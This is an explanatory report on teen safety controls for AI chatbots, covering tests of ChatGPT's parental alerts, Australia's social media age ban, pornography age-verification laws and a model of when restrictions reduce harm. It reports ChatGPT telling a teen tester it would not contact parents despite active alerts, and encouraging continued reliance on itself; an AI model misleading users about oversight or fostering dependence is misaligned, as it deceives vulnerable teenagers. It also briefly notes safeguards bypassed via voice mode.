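Common Sense Media tested whether OpenAI's controls worked as parents would expect. Its staff ran more than 4,000 prompts between July and September 2026, about half of them after the teen version launched. Most of the accounts they used belonged to invented teenagers aged 13 to 17. Its *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

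To test the alerts, staff opened more than a dozen new free accounts and linked each to a parent account. They posed as one of four teenagers: a 14-year-old with suicidal thoughts, a 13-year-old who self-harmed, and a 16-year-old and a 17-year-old with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the testers were explicit about the danger from the first few exchanges. No parent account received an alert.

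Common Sense Media doesn't give the exact number of accounts. It tried four conversation lengths with each of the four characters, and also an hour-long conversation with two of them. That would make 18 conversations if each ran once.

Alerts did arrive elsewhere in the testing. Before the launch, one linked account produced two alerts over several weeks, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. After the launch, another account produced two more, one about self-harm and one about disordered eating. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) based its headline on the second account.

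The 450 prompts produced two alerts, one for each of the main subjects OpenAI promises to watch for, and each arrived within an hour of testing on that subject. Treating this as a detection rate of 0.4% would be misleading, because psychiatrists had judged that only 251 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, and no parent would want 251 messages. It is more worrying that neither alert was repeated as the conversations continued, and that neither gave the time of the chat that triggered it.

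### OpenAI's reply, and what so few accounts can show

OpenAI said most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The company checks a parent's identity before linking accounts, which can take several hours. A spokesperson told Tech Times UK that, once accounts are linked, OpenAI has committed to sending alerts within an hour.

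Common Sense Media learned about the delay only after its tests. It then checked its records and found that some of the accounts had been linked for less than the three hours OpenAI said were necessary, and others for longer. It stood by its findings but didn't publish the number of accounts in each group, which would help most to settle the dispute.

Suppose only six accounts had been linked for long enough. If alerts worked half the time, they would fail on all six accounts less than 2% of the time, so six failures would be strong evidence against a reliable system. But the true success rate could still be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 18 valid accounts, that upper limit would fall to about 15%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the testers used only four characters and worked from one part of California.

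Common Sense Media also concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is. The evidence for this is much weaker. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of sensitive conversations, but they were also paid accounts and had hundreds of chances to trigger an alert. The new accounts were free and had one conversation each. To find out whether history matters, testers would need to run the same conversation on accounts of the same age and type, some with a history of sensitive chats and some with only homework chats.

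Because of the delay, a parent who links accounts out of fear for their child that evening may get no alerts until the next day. OpenAI added the waiting time to its help pages only after the test. Common Sense Media says some mental health apps for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure, though ChatGPT has far more users to monitor.

ABC News notes that Common Sense Media, which ran the test, receives funding from other technology companies and from OpenAI, the company it tested. If anything, that funding would give it a reason to be lenient.

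### What the teen version said to testers

An alert is a second safeguard, after the chatbot's own reply. Common Sense Media ran the same mental health prompts before and after the launch. The table shows the replies to the 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to need a crisis resource.

| What the reply did | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
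| Referred the teenager to a particular kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of the resources the testers counted | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The teen version may not have caused these changes, because OpenAI could have updated the underlying model in the same weeks. OpenAI disputes the decline and told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that its own larger-scale data showed more hotline information appearing for under-18s over the period. Both could be right, because the share of test replies that named a hotline rose sharply for drug use but fell for depression, and real teenagers raise subjects in different proportions from the test.

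The results on companionship were also mixed. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, both before and after the teen version launched. But when a tester wrote that friends thought the tester talked to it too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me," as it had before the launch. It reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when testers described a threat from another person, but rarely did so when the problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. The teen version therefore did less to prevent that attachment than OpenAI's launch post promised.

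The time controls were less strict than their names suggest. Quiet Hours did shut the app, but testers found a way around it. They could also leave the tutoring mode during the hours a parent had set for study. OpenAI told Fried this was intentional. Reminders to take a break appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts.

None of these protections applies to a teenager using an adult account. Testers used ChatGPT accounts with an adult birth date for a week, and its age prediction never switched the accounts to the teen version, even after the testers wrote that they were 13. OpenAI says a prediction can take up to two weeks, so the test may have been too short.

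### How many parents switch the controls on

OpenAI's launch post doesn't say how many families have linked accounts. Torney and Radesky asked for that number the same day in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. They also wrote that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. They based this mainly on experience with social media and gave no figure, so their claim is an informed judgement.

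The number of families who link their accounts could easily matter more than the quality of the alerts. Suppose one in five teenage users has a linked parent, and alerts reach those parents in half of the serious cases involving their children. Parents would then be alerted to 10% of all serious cases. Perfect alerts would raise this to 20%, and any further increase would require more families to link their accounts.

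Parents also have to know that a product exists before they can turn on its controls. In Australia, only 43% of the parents of children who used AI companions knew about the use. Even if all of them had turned on the controls, more than half of the children would have had no parent supervising the account.

Download approval doesn't have this limitation, because the parent learns about the app from the request. But it helps only if someone has set up the phone as a child's.

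### Whether controls reduce use or harm

A test with invented teenagers can show whether an alert arrives, but not whether real teenagers with linked accounts use chatbots less or are harmed less. OpenAI reports early gains in student performance from tools like its tutoring mode, but its launch post contains no similar evidence for the parental controls.

Comparing families that use controls with families that don't could make controls look better or worse than they are. Parents who set controls may also supervise their children more closely in other ways, so their children might have done better anyway. Other parents turn to controls because a child is already in trouble, as Sewell Setzer's parents did when they took his phone, and a survey with many such families would make controls look harmful.

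A randomised trial would avoid both problems. Researchers could offer a random half of a large group of families help with setting up controls, then compare everyone offered help, including those who ignored the offer, with the other half. They would have to measure chatbot use on every device, and also distress, sleep and serious incidents, since less time with a chatbot doesn't necessarily mean less harm.

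Such a trial should also test each type of control separately. Blocking an app at night, warning a parent about self-harm and listing a week's topics are different interventions, and a general finding that "parental controls work" would do little to help a parent decide which to turn on.

### Watching, hiding and talking

The main argument against monitoring is that it may teach teenagers to hide what they do. A teenager who expects a parent to read an alert and take the phone away has a reason to use another account or a product the parent doesn't know about. The parent then sees less than before, and the teenager may be less willing to ask for help when something goes wrong.

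The evidence that monitoring leads children to hide things is suggestive at best. *Connected, curious, cautious* (Burton, Lister and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,454 Australian children aged 10 to 17 and found that 13% had an online profile they didn't want their parents to know about. Hiding is fairly common, but the figure doesn't show that monitoring causes it. Some parents start monitoring because they already suspect that a child is hiding something.

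The same survey has better evidence on parents talking with their children. Among children whose parents regularly encouraged them to speak up about anything online that made them feel unsafe, 95% said they would tell their parents, compared with 81% of the other children. When asked how they keep themselves safe, 59% of the first group and 24% of the second listed talking to their parents.

This is a correlation too. Parents who get on well with their children probably find it easier to invite such conversations, and their children would be more likely to confide in them even without an invitation. The 95% is also based on what children said they would do, and they may act differently after months of secret conversations with a chatbot.

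Even if encouragement caused the whole difference, extending it to all the children would raise the share who said they would tell only from roughly 90% to 95%, because about 65% already had parents who encouraged them regularly. The share who actually talk to their parents as a habit could rise more, from about 47% to 59%.

Only 9% of the children said a parent had talked to them in the past year about how people can use or misuse generative AI, although 42% had used it. The survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025, so parents may well discuss AI more now. Older teenagers talked to their parents about their online lives less often than younger children did.

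Experts advise combining controls with discussion. The American Psychological Association recommends that parents talk with their teenagers about AI use and set boundaries together, according to TechRepublic. When OpenAI launched its first parental controls in 2025, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said they work best alongside ongoing conversations and clear family rules, according to BetaNews' *OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT*. The advice is sensible, but neither statement cites a trial comparing agreed rules with imposed ones.

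Some designs make it easier for parents and teenagers to agree. Teenagers can see the same list of topics that Meta shows their parents, and Meta suggests looking at it together. Software that secretly copies messages to a parent would reveal far more, but a teenager who discovered it would have good reason to distrust the parent.

A family could agree in advance which subjects would trigger an alert, what the parent would do on receiving one, and when they would review the rules. The agreement would be easier to keep if the teenager knew they wouldn't automatically lose the phone for reporting a disturbing conversation. It would do little to stop a teenager determined to keep an AI companion secret. A parent may also reasonably want a firmer block for a 10-year-old than for a 17-year-old.

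### Teenagers who need confidential help

For some teenagers, a parent is the wrong person to alert. In Common Sense Media's test, a tester posing as a 14-year-old with an abusive father wrote that the father would hurt her if ChatGPT contacted him. Common Sense Media counted the missing alert as a failure, but an alert might have made things worse for a real girl in that position. OpenAI's reviewers might have withheld the alert for that reason, though the company's replies to the test don't suggest they did.

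Similar problems arise for teenagers who ask about their sexuality, a pregnancy or drug use. Meta's vague topics help them, because a parent who sees "Relationships" can't tell whether the teenager asked about identity or a quarrel with a friend. A more precise list would help parents spot an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, but it would also expose teenagers who have good reasons for privacy.

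Teenagers also need to know how private their conversations are. On one linked account with alerts turned on, ChatGPT told a tester that it wouldn't contact their parents. A teenager who believed that might reveal something they would otherwise tell only a doctor or a helpline, and then find that a parent had received an alert. Telling teenagers at the start which subjects can lead to an alert would be more honest, though some would then keep those subjects to themselves.

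One improvement would be to let teenagers choose another adult to receive alerts, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. ChatGPT lets only one parent or guardian link to a teenager's account. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets users name someone for the company to notify about a serious suicide risk, but only adults can use it.

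## What age limits on social media and pornography sites achieved

Minors were getting around age limits long before AI companions existed, and there is better evidence on some of those earlier limits. The oldest grew out of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998, an American law meant to give parents a say. It requires commercial websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13. According to *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011), consent was costly and technically awkward to collect, so most general sites, including Facebook, barred under-13s in their terms of service.

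### Parents who helped their children lie

*Why Parents Help Children Violate Facebook's 13+ Rule* (Social Media Collective, 2011) reports a July 2011 survey of 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14. More than a third said their child had joined Facebook before reaching its minimum age of 13. About two-thirds of those parents, or roughly a quarter of all the parents surveyed, had helped create the account. The true number of under-age users was probably higher, because parents can't report accounts they don't know about.

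boyd and colleagues concluded that COPPA had undermined the choice it was meant to protect. A parent who thought a 12-year-old was ready for Facebook couldn't give consent, because Facebook didn't ask for it. The parent could only say no or help the child enter a false birth date.

Children obeyed the rule no better 13 years later. Medianet (2025) reports that 80% of Australian children aged 8 to 12 used social media in 2024. Of those users, 54% used a parent's or carer's account and 36% had their own. Of the children with their own accounts, 77% had help setting them up, usually from a parent or carer. The 80% figure overstates rule-breaking, since the most popular service was YouTube, which anyone can watch without an account. But about 29% of all children in the age group had their own account, and most of the platforms that eSafety questioned relied only on users to state their own age.

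A false birth date entered to get past one age limit can also get a child past later ones. A 10-year-old who claims to be 13 will be listed as 18 at age 15. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a girl who added two years to her age when she signed up at 12. She was 14 when Australia raised the minimum age to 16, but the platform listed her as 16. An AI companion that relies on the birth date from an old account would have the same error.

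### What Australia's law requires

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. eSafety considered that the law covered ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Parents can't consent to an exception, but neither they nor their children face a penalty if a child keeps an account.

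The duty covers only accounts, so no one breaches it when a 13-year-old watches YouTube without logging in. To establish that a platform broke the law, eSafety would have to show that the platform's systems and processes as a whole fell short of reasonable steps. Showing that some under-16s still have accounts would not be enough. A court would ultimately decide what was reasonable.

eSafety's guidance says that platforms can't rely only on self-declaration. It recommends several checks in succession, so that a user who passes a face scan but later shows signs of being under 16 has to pass a stronger check, such as one based on a bank record or an identity document. The maximum penalty was initially A$49.5 million.

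### Millions of accounts removed, most children still there

By mid-December 2025, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. By early March, they had stopped more than 300,000 others. But in a survey in eSafety's March 2026 compliance update, about seven in ten parents whose child had an account on Instagram (69.1%), Snapchat (69.4%) or TikTok (69.3%) before the ban said the child still had it. The share was 63.6% for Facebook and 48.5% for YouTube.

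Both results can be true, because the first counts accounts and the second counts children. For example, a 14-year-old might have two TikTok accounts, an Instagram account and a forgotten Snapchat account. If the platforms remove the Snapchat account and one of the TikTok accounts, the official total of removed accounts rises by two, but she can still use TikTok and Instagram.

Forgotten and duplicate accounts must make up a large part of the 4.7 million that platforms removed. Australia has roughly 1.9 million children aged 10 to 15. If eSafety's later survey of that age group is representative, they were actively using about 2.5 million accounts before the ban, counting one per child per platform. The platforms removed nearly twice that many, but by March and April the number in active use had fallen by only about half a million. Some of the difference will be due to removed accounts that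 belonged to younger children and new accounts that children opened.

eSafety itself warned against using the total to judge compliance. Platforms had to remove dormant accounts too, since otherwise a child could have switched to an old one. Some companies offer several services through a single login, and they may have restricted a child's access to a service the child had never tried.

*Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Meta said it had removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to under-16s in the ban's first year. The same caution applies to this newer figure, because Meta cannot count the accounts of children it failed to recognise as under 16.

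The parent survey also has limits. eSafety's *Under the new age restrictions* (2026) surveyed 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 between 19 January and 2 February 2026, using a panel recruited at random. Random recruitment is a strength, but parents had to recall which accounts their child had before the ban, and they may wrongly assume that a child who has stopped mentioning Snapchat no longer uses it.

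### The latest official evaluation

The most recent official results come from eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), published in July with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as academic partner. Its main advantage over the parent survey is that the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, answered questions before the ban and about three months after it began.

The share of children with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a platform in the previous four weeks, with or without an account, fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%. Children reported using social media about as often as before.

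Of all the children followed, 37% had an account both before and after the law came in, 13% lost every account they had, and 5% had one only afterwards. So about seven in ten of the original account holders kept at least one account, and about one in ten of the other children got one despite the law. Most of the 13% who lost all their accounts kept using a restricted platform without one. Only 3% of all the children had given up both their accounts and the platforms.

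Parents had reported a much larger fall in account ownership, from 49.7% to 31.3%. Part of the difference is probably because parents didn't know about some accounts their children still had. The surveys also covered slightly different ages, and some children may have regained accounts between January and April.

The children also explained why they still had an account. They could give more than one reason.

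| Reason | Share of children who still had an account | Did the child get round a check? |
|---|---|---|
| The platform had not asked them to confirm their age | 50.2% | No |
| Their account listed their age as 16 or over | 37.1% | Gave a false age, perhaps years earlier |
| The platform's age check got their age wrong | 18.2% | Not necessarily |
| They got round the limit by some other method, such as someone else's identity document | 12.0% | Yes |
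| A parent helped them | 10.9% | Yes, with help |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% | Yes |
| They used a virtual private network | 7.4% | Yes |

A virtual private network (VPN) hides a user's location, so a website may treat an Australian as someone from a country without the ban. Only about 3% of all the children in the survey said they had kept an account this way, although public debate about age limits often focuses on VPNs. Most of the children had no need for a VPN, because no platform had challenged them.

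The evaluation has no comparison group. The children were several months older at the second survey and had started a new school year. Social media use generally rises with age, so without the ban some children would have opened accounts during those months. The fall from 52.4% to 42.1% may therefore understate the ban's effect. eSafety planned further surveys at six, 12 and 24 months.

### Two independent studies

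*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 Australians aged 12 to 17 from before the ban until three months after it began. The older teenagers can serve as a rough comparison. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms. Daily use was stable at ages 12 to 13, fell slightly at 14 to 15 and rose among those over 16. If use among 14- and 15-year-olds would otherwise have risen too, the ban had a somewhat larger effect on them than the slight fall suggests.

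About two-thirds of the participants had met an age check, but often they only had to state their age. Between 15% and 19% reported using a fake account, and between 9% and 29% reported using someone else's. Borrowing an account is thus at least as common as VPN use was in the official evaluation, and probably more common, though the two studies used different questions and age groups.

A later study suggests that many teenagers still had social media accounts seven months into the ban. Researchers from James Cook and Deakin universities surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). Only 60 had been asked to verify their age, and 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. At least 26 teenagers must therefore have lost one account and still had another,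 which is nearly half of those who lost an account.

Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024, but the comparison is weak because the groups contained different teenagers and were surveyed more than two years apart. The sample is also small, though large enough to show that most 14- and 15-year-olds had not left social media.

### How platforms let children stay

eSafety's compliance update describes practices that help to explain these results. At least one platform told users who had already said they were under 16 that they could take an age check if their stated age was wrong. The company said it wanted to avoid blocking older teenagers who had entered the wrong date. But it was also inviting 14- and 15-year-olds to try facial age estimation, which is least reliable for people close to the age limit.

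Some platforms let users repeat the same age check more than ten times, although good practice is no more than five. If a 15-year-old has a 10% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, she has a 41% chance of getting in within five attempts and a 72% chance within 12. Real attempts are not fully independent, but extra attempts never lower her chance of getting in.

Parents who tried to enforce the ban met obstacles too. Some platforms asked people who reported a child to prove they were the parent, such as with a lawyer's letter, but didn't ask for the same proof when someone claiming to be a parent vouched that a child was 16. In other cases, moderators searched a reported account for signs of the owner's age and left it open if they found none, though they could have asked for an age check.

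Most platforms had no independent age check at or near sign-up. Some relied on age prediction that took months to flag a child with confidence. Others had not opted to receive age signals from app stores, though some of these platforms had argued for years that app stores should do more of the checking.

eSafety opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. In June 2026, the government introduced a bill to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*. By October, the communications minister was saying that eSafety was using its new powers to prepare a case against the platforms' owners, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Social media ban*.

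The Australian government has compared its social media ban to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. The comparison is fair in one respect, because a drinking age can be worthwhile even if many teenagers drink. But the ban's first months mostly tested what happens when platforms don't ask for proof of age. That makes them a poor test of the age limit itself, just as a shop that never asked young customers for proof would be a poor test of a drinking age.

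### Where the time went, and what parents noticed

Some other online activities became more common among children. The share who used messaging platforms at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and daily online gaming rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. Pinterest use, which eSafety had not assessed as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Children may have switched to these services from restricted ones, but eSafety cautions that some of the changes may be normal fluctuation. Children also tend to message more as they get older.

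There was no significant change in how often the children used AI chatbots, including companions. This is some evidence that a social media ban does not send children to chatbots, but it is weak because so few of the children had given up social media. The question also covered ChatGPT, so a small shift towards companions would be hard to detect.

Among parents of children who had recently used social media, the share who didn't know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Children may have become more secretive, or parents may have assumed that the ban had worked. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since children had little to fear from the law itself. The increase appeared only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds, a pattern that isn't obviously explained by either possibility.

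Children's sense of what was normal changed more than their behaviour. The share who agreed that most children their age used social media fell from 85.1% before the ban to 74.0% afterwards, and the share who thought that children without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. If those beliefs keep weakening, the ban could have a larger effect later, because fewer children would feel they had to join.

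### Searches after American pornography laws

Pornography sites are in some ways a closer parallel to AI companions than social media is, because people use them alone and can easily switch to another site. Louisiana began requiring age checks on pornography sites in January 2023, and 25 states had similar laws by January 2026. The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law 6–3 in June 2025, and Liu and Scheffler take the ruling as a sign that mandatory age checks will last.

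In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used Google search data to study Louisiana and 17 other states. Interest in a website also changes with the season, the news and much else, so they used a method called synthetic control rather than simply comparing searches before and after each law.

For each state with a law, the method builds a comparison from a mixture of states without one. The mixture might be 50% one state, 30% another and 20% a third, with the proportions chosen so that its searches closely matched those in the state before the law. After the law takes effect, searches in the mixture show roughly what would have happened without the law. If searches for a site fall to 60 in the state with the law while the mixture stays at 100, the estimated effect is a fall of 40%.

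The method works only if nothing else changed in the real state at the same time. The twin can also be sensitive to choices such as which states to include. The researchers therefore published their plan in advance and repeated the analysis under many reasonable choices (a multiverse analysis). This makes it much harder to pick the one version that gives a striking result.

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* reports that three months after age-verification laws, searches for the largest complying site were down 51%. Searches for the largest site that ignored the laws were up 48.1%, and searches for VPN services were up about 24%. Lang, Listyg and colleagues published a revised version, titled *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), in a law journal.

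The fall and the first rise are percentages of different starting points, so they may not cancel out even though they are similar in size. Suppose a state had 100 searches a day for the complying site and 50 for the other. The first would lose 51 searches and the second would gain 24, which is less than half the loss. The data also cover searches rather than visits, so they leave out people who type in a site's address, and a person may search for a VPN without using one.

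*Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* (Ford, 2025) points out that many "complying" sites, including Pornhub, blocked everyone in most of the affected states instead of checking ages. Adults there who were willing to show a driving licence had no way to do so. Much of the change in searches is therefore a response to closed sites rather than to age checks.

### What happened to 100 hours

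*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* measures behaviour more directly, using individuals' browsing records. It finds that the American restrictions reduced total time on adult sites by only about 10%. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access and were unaffected, 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved from complying sites to others, and 10 disappeared.

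The effect of a single site's block is best measured against the 50 hours spent on sites that restricted access. About 60% of that time continued on those sites through VPNs, 20% moved to other sites and 20% stopped. A complying site that counted only visitors who still appeared to come from the affected states could have reported almost complete success.

The effect of a law also depends heavily on how much of the market it reaches. Even if nobody had used a VPN or moved to another site, the restrictions would have cut total time by only half, because the other half was spent on sites that ignored the law.

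### Britain since July 2025

Pornography sites in Britain had to introduce "highly effective" age checks in July 2025. Most large sites stayed open to adults who passed them, which makes Britain a better test of age checks than most American states. Ofcom counted 69 million completed checks, but that figure doesn't show how many minors the checks stopped.

According to Similarweb, Pornhub lost nearly half of its British visits in the first two weeks, and its owner, Aylo, later put the fall at 77%. Aylo has a reason to stress its losses, because it opposes this kind of law and argues that it sends users to sites that don't comply. Both figures also overstate the fall because they count British visitors who use VPNs as visitors from other countries.

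According to Ofcom's data, daily use of VPN apps in Britain roughly doubled after the checks began, to more than a million people, and then dropped back during the autumn. The drop suggests that some people installed a VPN out of curiosity or irritation and then stopped using it. Others may have decided that an age check was less trouble.

### Adults who want privacy and minors who want in

None of these totals shows how many of the people avoiding a check were minors, because a 15-year-old using a VPN looks the same in the traffic data as an adult using one. An adult may use a VPN because they don't want a pornography site, or the company that checks ages for it, to hold a copy of their passport.

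Adults so far outnumber minors that the totals mostly reflect what adults do. Suppose a site had 1,000 local visitors, 950 adults and 50 minors, and 30% of the adults switched to a VPN when checks began. VPNs would remove 285 people from the local count if no minors used one, and 335 if all of them did. Ordinary changes in traffic could easily obscure a difference that small, so the totals might not show whether all of the minors evaded the check this way or none did.

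Surveys of children avoid this problem because all the respondents are minors. In a BMG Research survey, 39% of British children said they had got past an age check, but that includes checks of every kind, so the figure doesn't measure how often checks on pornography sites fail. Children may also be especially reluctant to admit looking for pornography.

A more private age check could help separate adults from minors among VPN users. If sites began accepting anonymous proof of age and VPN use then fell, the people who stopped using VPNs would mostly be adults who had objected to showing identification, since minors could not use the new option without borrowing an adult's proof. Some adults who distrust any check would keep using VPNs, so the number of remaining users would only give an upper limit on the number of minors.

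### What carries over to AI companions

In Australia, half of the children who still had accounts said that a platform had never asked their age. Of the Australian findings, this is the most relevant to AI companions. eSafety had found the same weakness at four companion services in 2025.

In other respects, companions differ from both social media and pornography.

| | Social media | Pornography sites | AI companions |
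|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the user's friends on the same service | Yes | No | No |
| Cost of building a rival | Very high, because it needs many users | Low to moderate | Low |
| What the user loses on leaving | Friends, followers and posts | Little | A particular character and a shared history |
| Parents who might help a child join | Many | Very few | Probably few |

Social media is hard to leave or replace when friends use it. A teenager whose class is on Snapchat gains little by moving alone to an unknown app. If a well-enforced ban removed most of the class, the rest would have less reason to stay, so the ban could reduce use by more than the number of accounts it closed would suggest. A poorly enforced ban can fail because each child who remains gives the others a reason to come back.

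An AI companion works just as well when none of a teenager's classmates use it. A teenager blocked from one service can therefore move to another without persuading friends to follow, which makes switching easier than on social media. Quitting is also easier, because it doesn't mean giving up a group chat. An age limit on companions probably won't reach a tipping point at which use collapses, but compliance is also less likely to break down when enforcement is partial.

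Friends still matter because children tell each other about new apps. An older child, for example, introduced nine-year-old B.R. to Character.AI. A limit that keeps some children off a companion may therefore also reduce the number who hear of it.

Pornography sites are a better guide than social media to how substitutes could weaken limits on AI companions. eSafety could concentrate on five social media platforms because they held most of children's accounts. Companions also have a few large services, but a single developer can build a new one on an existing AI model and release it to the public, and it doesn't need other users to work. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found such developers recruiting on Reddit within months of Character.AI's ban. In the American pornography data, half of all time spent was already on sites that ignored the law. If small companions without age checks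 held a similar share of minors' use, even perfect enforcement against the large services would leave half of that use unaffected.

VPN use was a large part of the American result, but it may not carry over to AI companions. People used VPNs because the sites had closed in some places and not in others. A companion service that applied the same age limit in every country would give its users no reason to hide their location. Minors would have to give a false age, borrow an account or use another service, so the limit's success would depend more on the quality of the age check and the number of competing services.

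AI companions differ from social media and pornography sites because users can become attached to a particular character. Someone who can't open one pornography site will find much the same material on another. A teenager who has talked to one character every night for a year can copy its name and personality to a new service, but the replacement may not feel like the same companion, as one Reddit user in the Drexel study expected. Attached users should be less likely than pornography viewers to settle for a substitute, and more likely to try to get back into the service that blocked them. If a company closes its chats to minors, its heaviest young users will probably be more likely than new ones to open second accounts and dispute age checks.

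New users have no tie to a particular companion. A 13-year-old who is only curious will probably try whichever one lets her in, or lose interest if the first two don't. An age check at sign-up could therefore prevent much casual use, even if it did little about existing users, as long as the next service in the search results had one too.

Parents are also far less likely to help a child join a romantic chatbot than a social media site, given how few told Pew they would be comfortable with a teenager getting emotional support from any chatbot. Many parents helped their children join Facebook in 2011, and in Australia 10.9% of the children who still had social media accounts in 2026 said that a parent had helped them get round the ban. But a parent who lends a child a tablet can give the child access to an AI companion without approving of it.

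## When a restriction lowers total harm, and the dispute over which to choose

A limit on AI companions can keep many minors out and still do more harm than good if enough of those it blocks turn to something more harmful. A simple model shows how many that would take.

Suppose a service blocks a group of minors. A share r gets back in by using a false age or someone else's account. Another share s moves to a service that is h times as harmful. The rest stop using companions. If the average harm per minor was 1 before the block, it is r + s × h afterwards, so the block reduces harm in this group only if r + s × h is less than 1.

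With the invented values r = 0.3, s = 0.3 and h = 2, 30 of every 100 blocked minors get back in and suffer 30 units of harm in total. Another 30 move elsewhere and suffer 60 units, and 40 stop. Total harm falls only 10%, from 100 units to 90, even though the service has lost 70 of the 100 minors. With the same r and s, the block leaves total harm unchanged when h is about 2.3, which is (1 − r) divided by s.

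Most blocks also miss some minors. If this one reaches 80% of the minors on the service and changes nothing for the other 20%, total harm falls by 8%.

Each minor who stops removes one unit of harm, and each who moves to another service adds h − 1 units, where h is that service's harm relative to the restricted one. If the other service is twice as harmful, one minor has to stop to offset each one who moves, and if it is five times as harmful, four have to stop.

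### Which of these values anyone knows

The table shows how much the result depends on the inputs. All the values for h are invented.

| Case | r | s | h | Harm left, from a starting value of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.90 |
| More harmful alternatives | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.20 |
| Half of those who move choose something milder | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.25 on average | 0.68 |
| Shares from American pornography browsing | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.00 |
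| Few ways back and few alternatives | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 |

The pornography row uses the shares of time on restricted sites that continued through VPNs or moved elsewhere. Most of that time was adults', so the shares are a poor forecast of how minors would respond to limits on AI companions.

Nobody has measured r or s for an AI companion, even after Character.AI's ban. Australia's social media ban is not a good source for r, because many of the children who kept accounts had never faced an age check and so count among the minors the block missed.

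The share of minors a block reaches is easier to pin down, apart from those who borrow an adult's account.

The least certain value is h. Safety measures differ greatly between services, which suggests that some moves are dangerous, but no one can convert those differences into a ratio of harm. For some minors, h may be below 1. Common Sense Media's assessment of Character.AI says that a teenager who wants a non-judgmental listener may run less risk with an ordinary AI assistant. A ban that sends teenagers from a romantic chatbot to an assistant that refuses romance could reduce harm even if hardly any of them stopped chatting.

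### What the simple version leaves out

Minors who get back in may return to a different product. If a service closes its teen version, a 15-year-old who returns on an adult account loses the stricter filters. If the adult version were 1.5 times as harmful, total harm in the main example would be 0.45 + 0.6, or 1.05, and the block would make things slightly worse.

The model also treats all minors alike, although the most attached users probably suffer the most harm and have the strongest reason to find a way back. Suppose 10 of the 100 blocked minors are heavy users who each suffer ten times as much harm as the others, and five of them get back in, four move and one stops. If the totals for the whole group are still 30 who get back in, 30 who move and 40 who stop, harm rises by about 9% instead of falling by 10%. A survey that counted only how many minors left would miss this increase.

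A restriction reduces harm more among new users, because they have no character to miss. Suppose the service has 1,000 minors and another 300 would have joined over the next year. The check catches 80% of the newcomers too, but of those caught, only 10% get in anyway and 20% go elsewhere. Total harm across both groups then falls by about 15%, compared with 8% for existing users alone. A restriction that looks like a failure in its first months could therefore look modestly successful a few years later.

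Lost benefits are harder to include in the calculation. In the main example, 100 blocked minors suffer 10 fewer units of harm in total, and 40 of them give up companions. If each of those 40 also lost a quarter of a unit of benefit, the gain would disappear. Common Sense Media acknowledges that Character.AI can offer practice at handling peer pressure and a partner for writing stories. We don't know how those benefits compare with the harms, though the balance surely differs between a teenager writing long stories and one who talks to a single character all night.

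### Keeping all minors out

Robbie Torney, who directs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, told Pluribus News that lawmakers should prevent minors from using AI companions. The group's best argument is that the benefits and the dangers come from the same product. A chatbot that helps a teenager rehearse an apology will also play almost any other role the teenager asks for, and the company profits when the conversation continues. Safeguards for teenagers may also fail. Some testers found that switching to voice mode removed Character.AI's safeguards.

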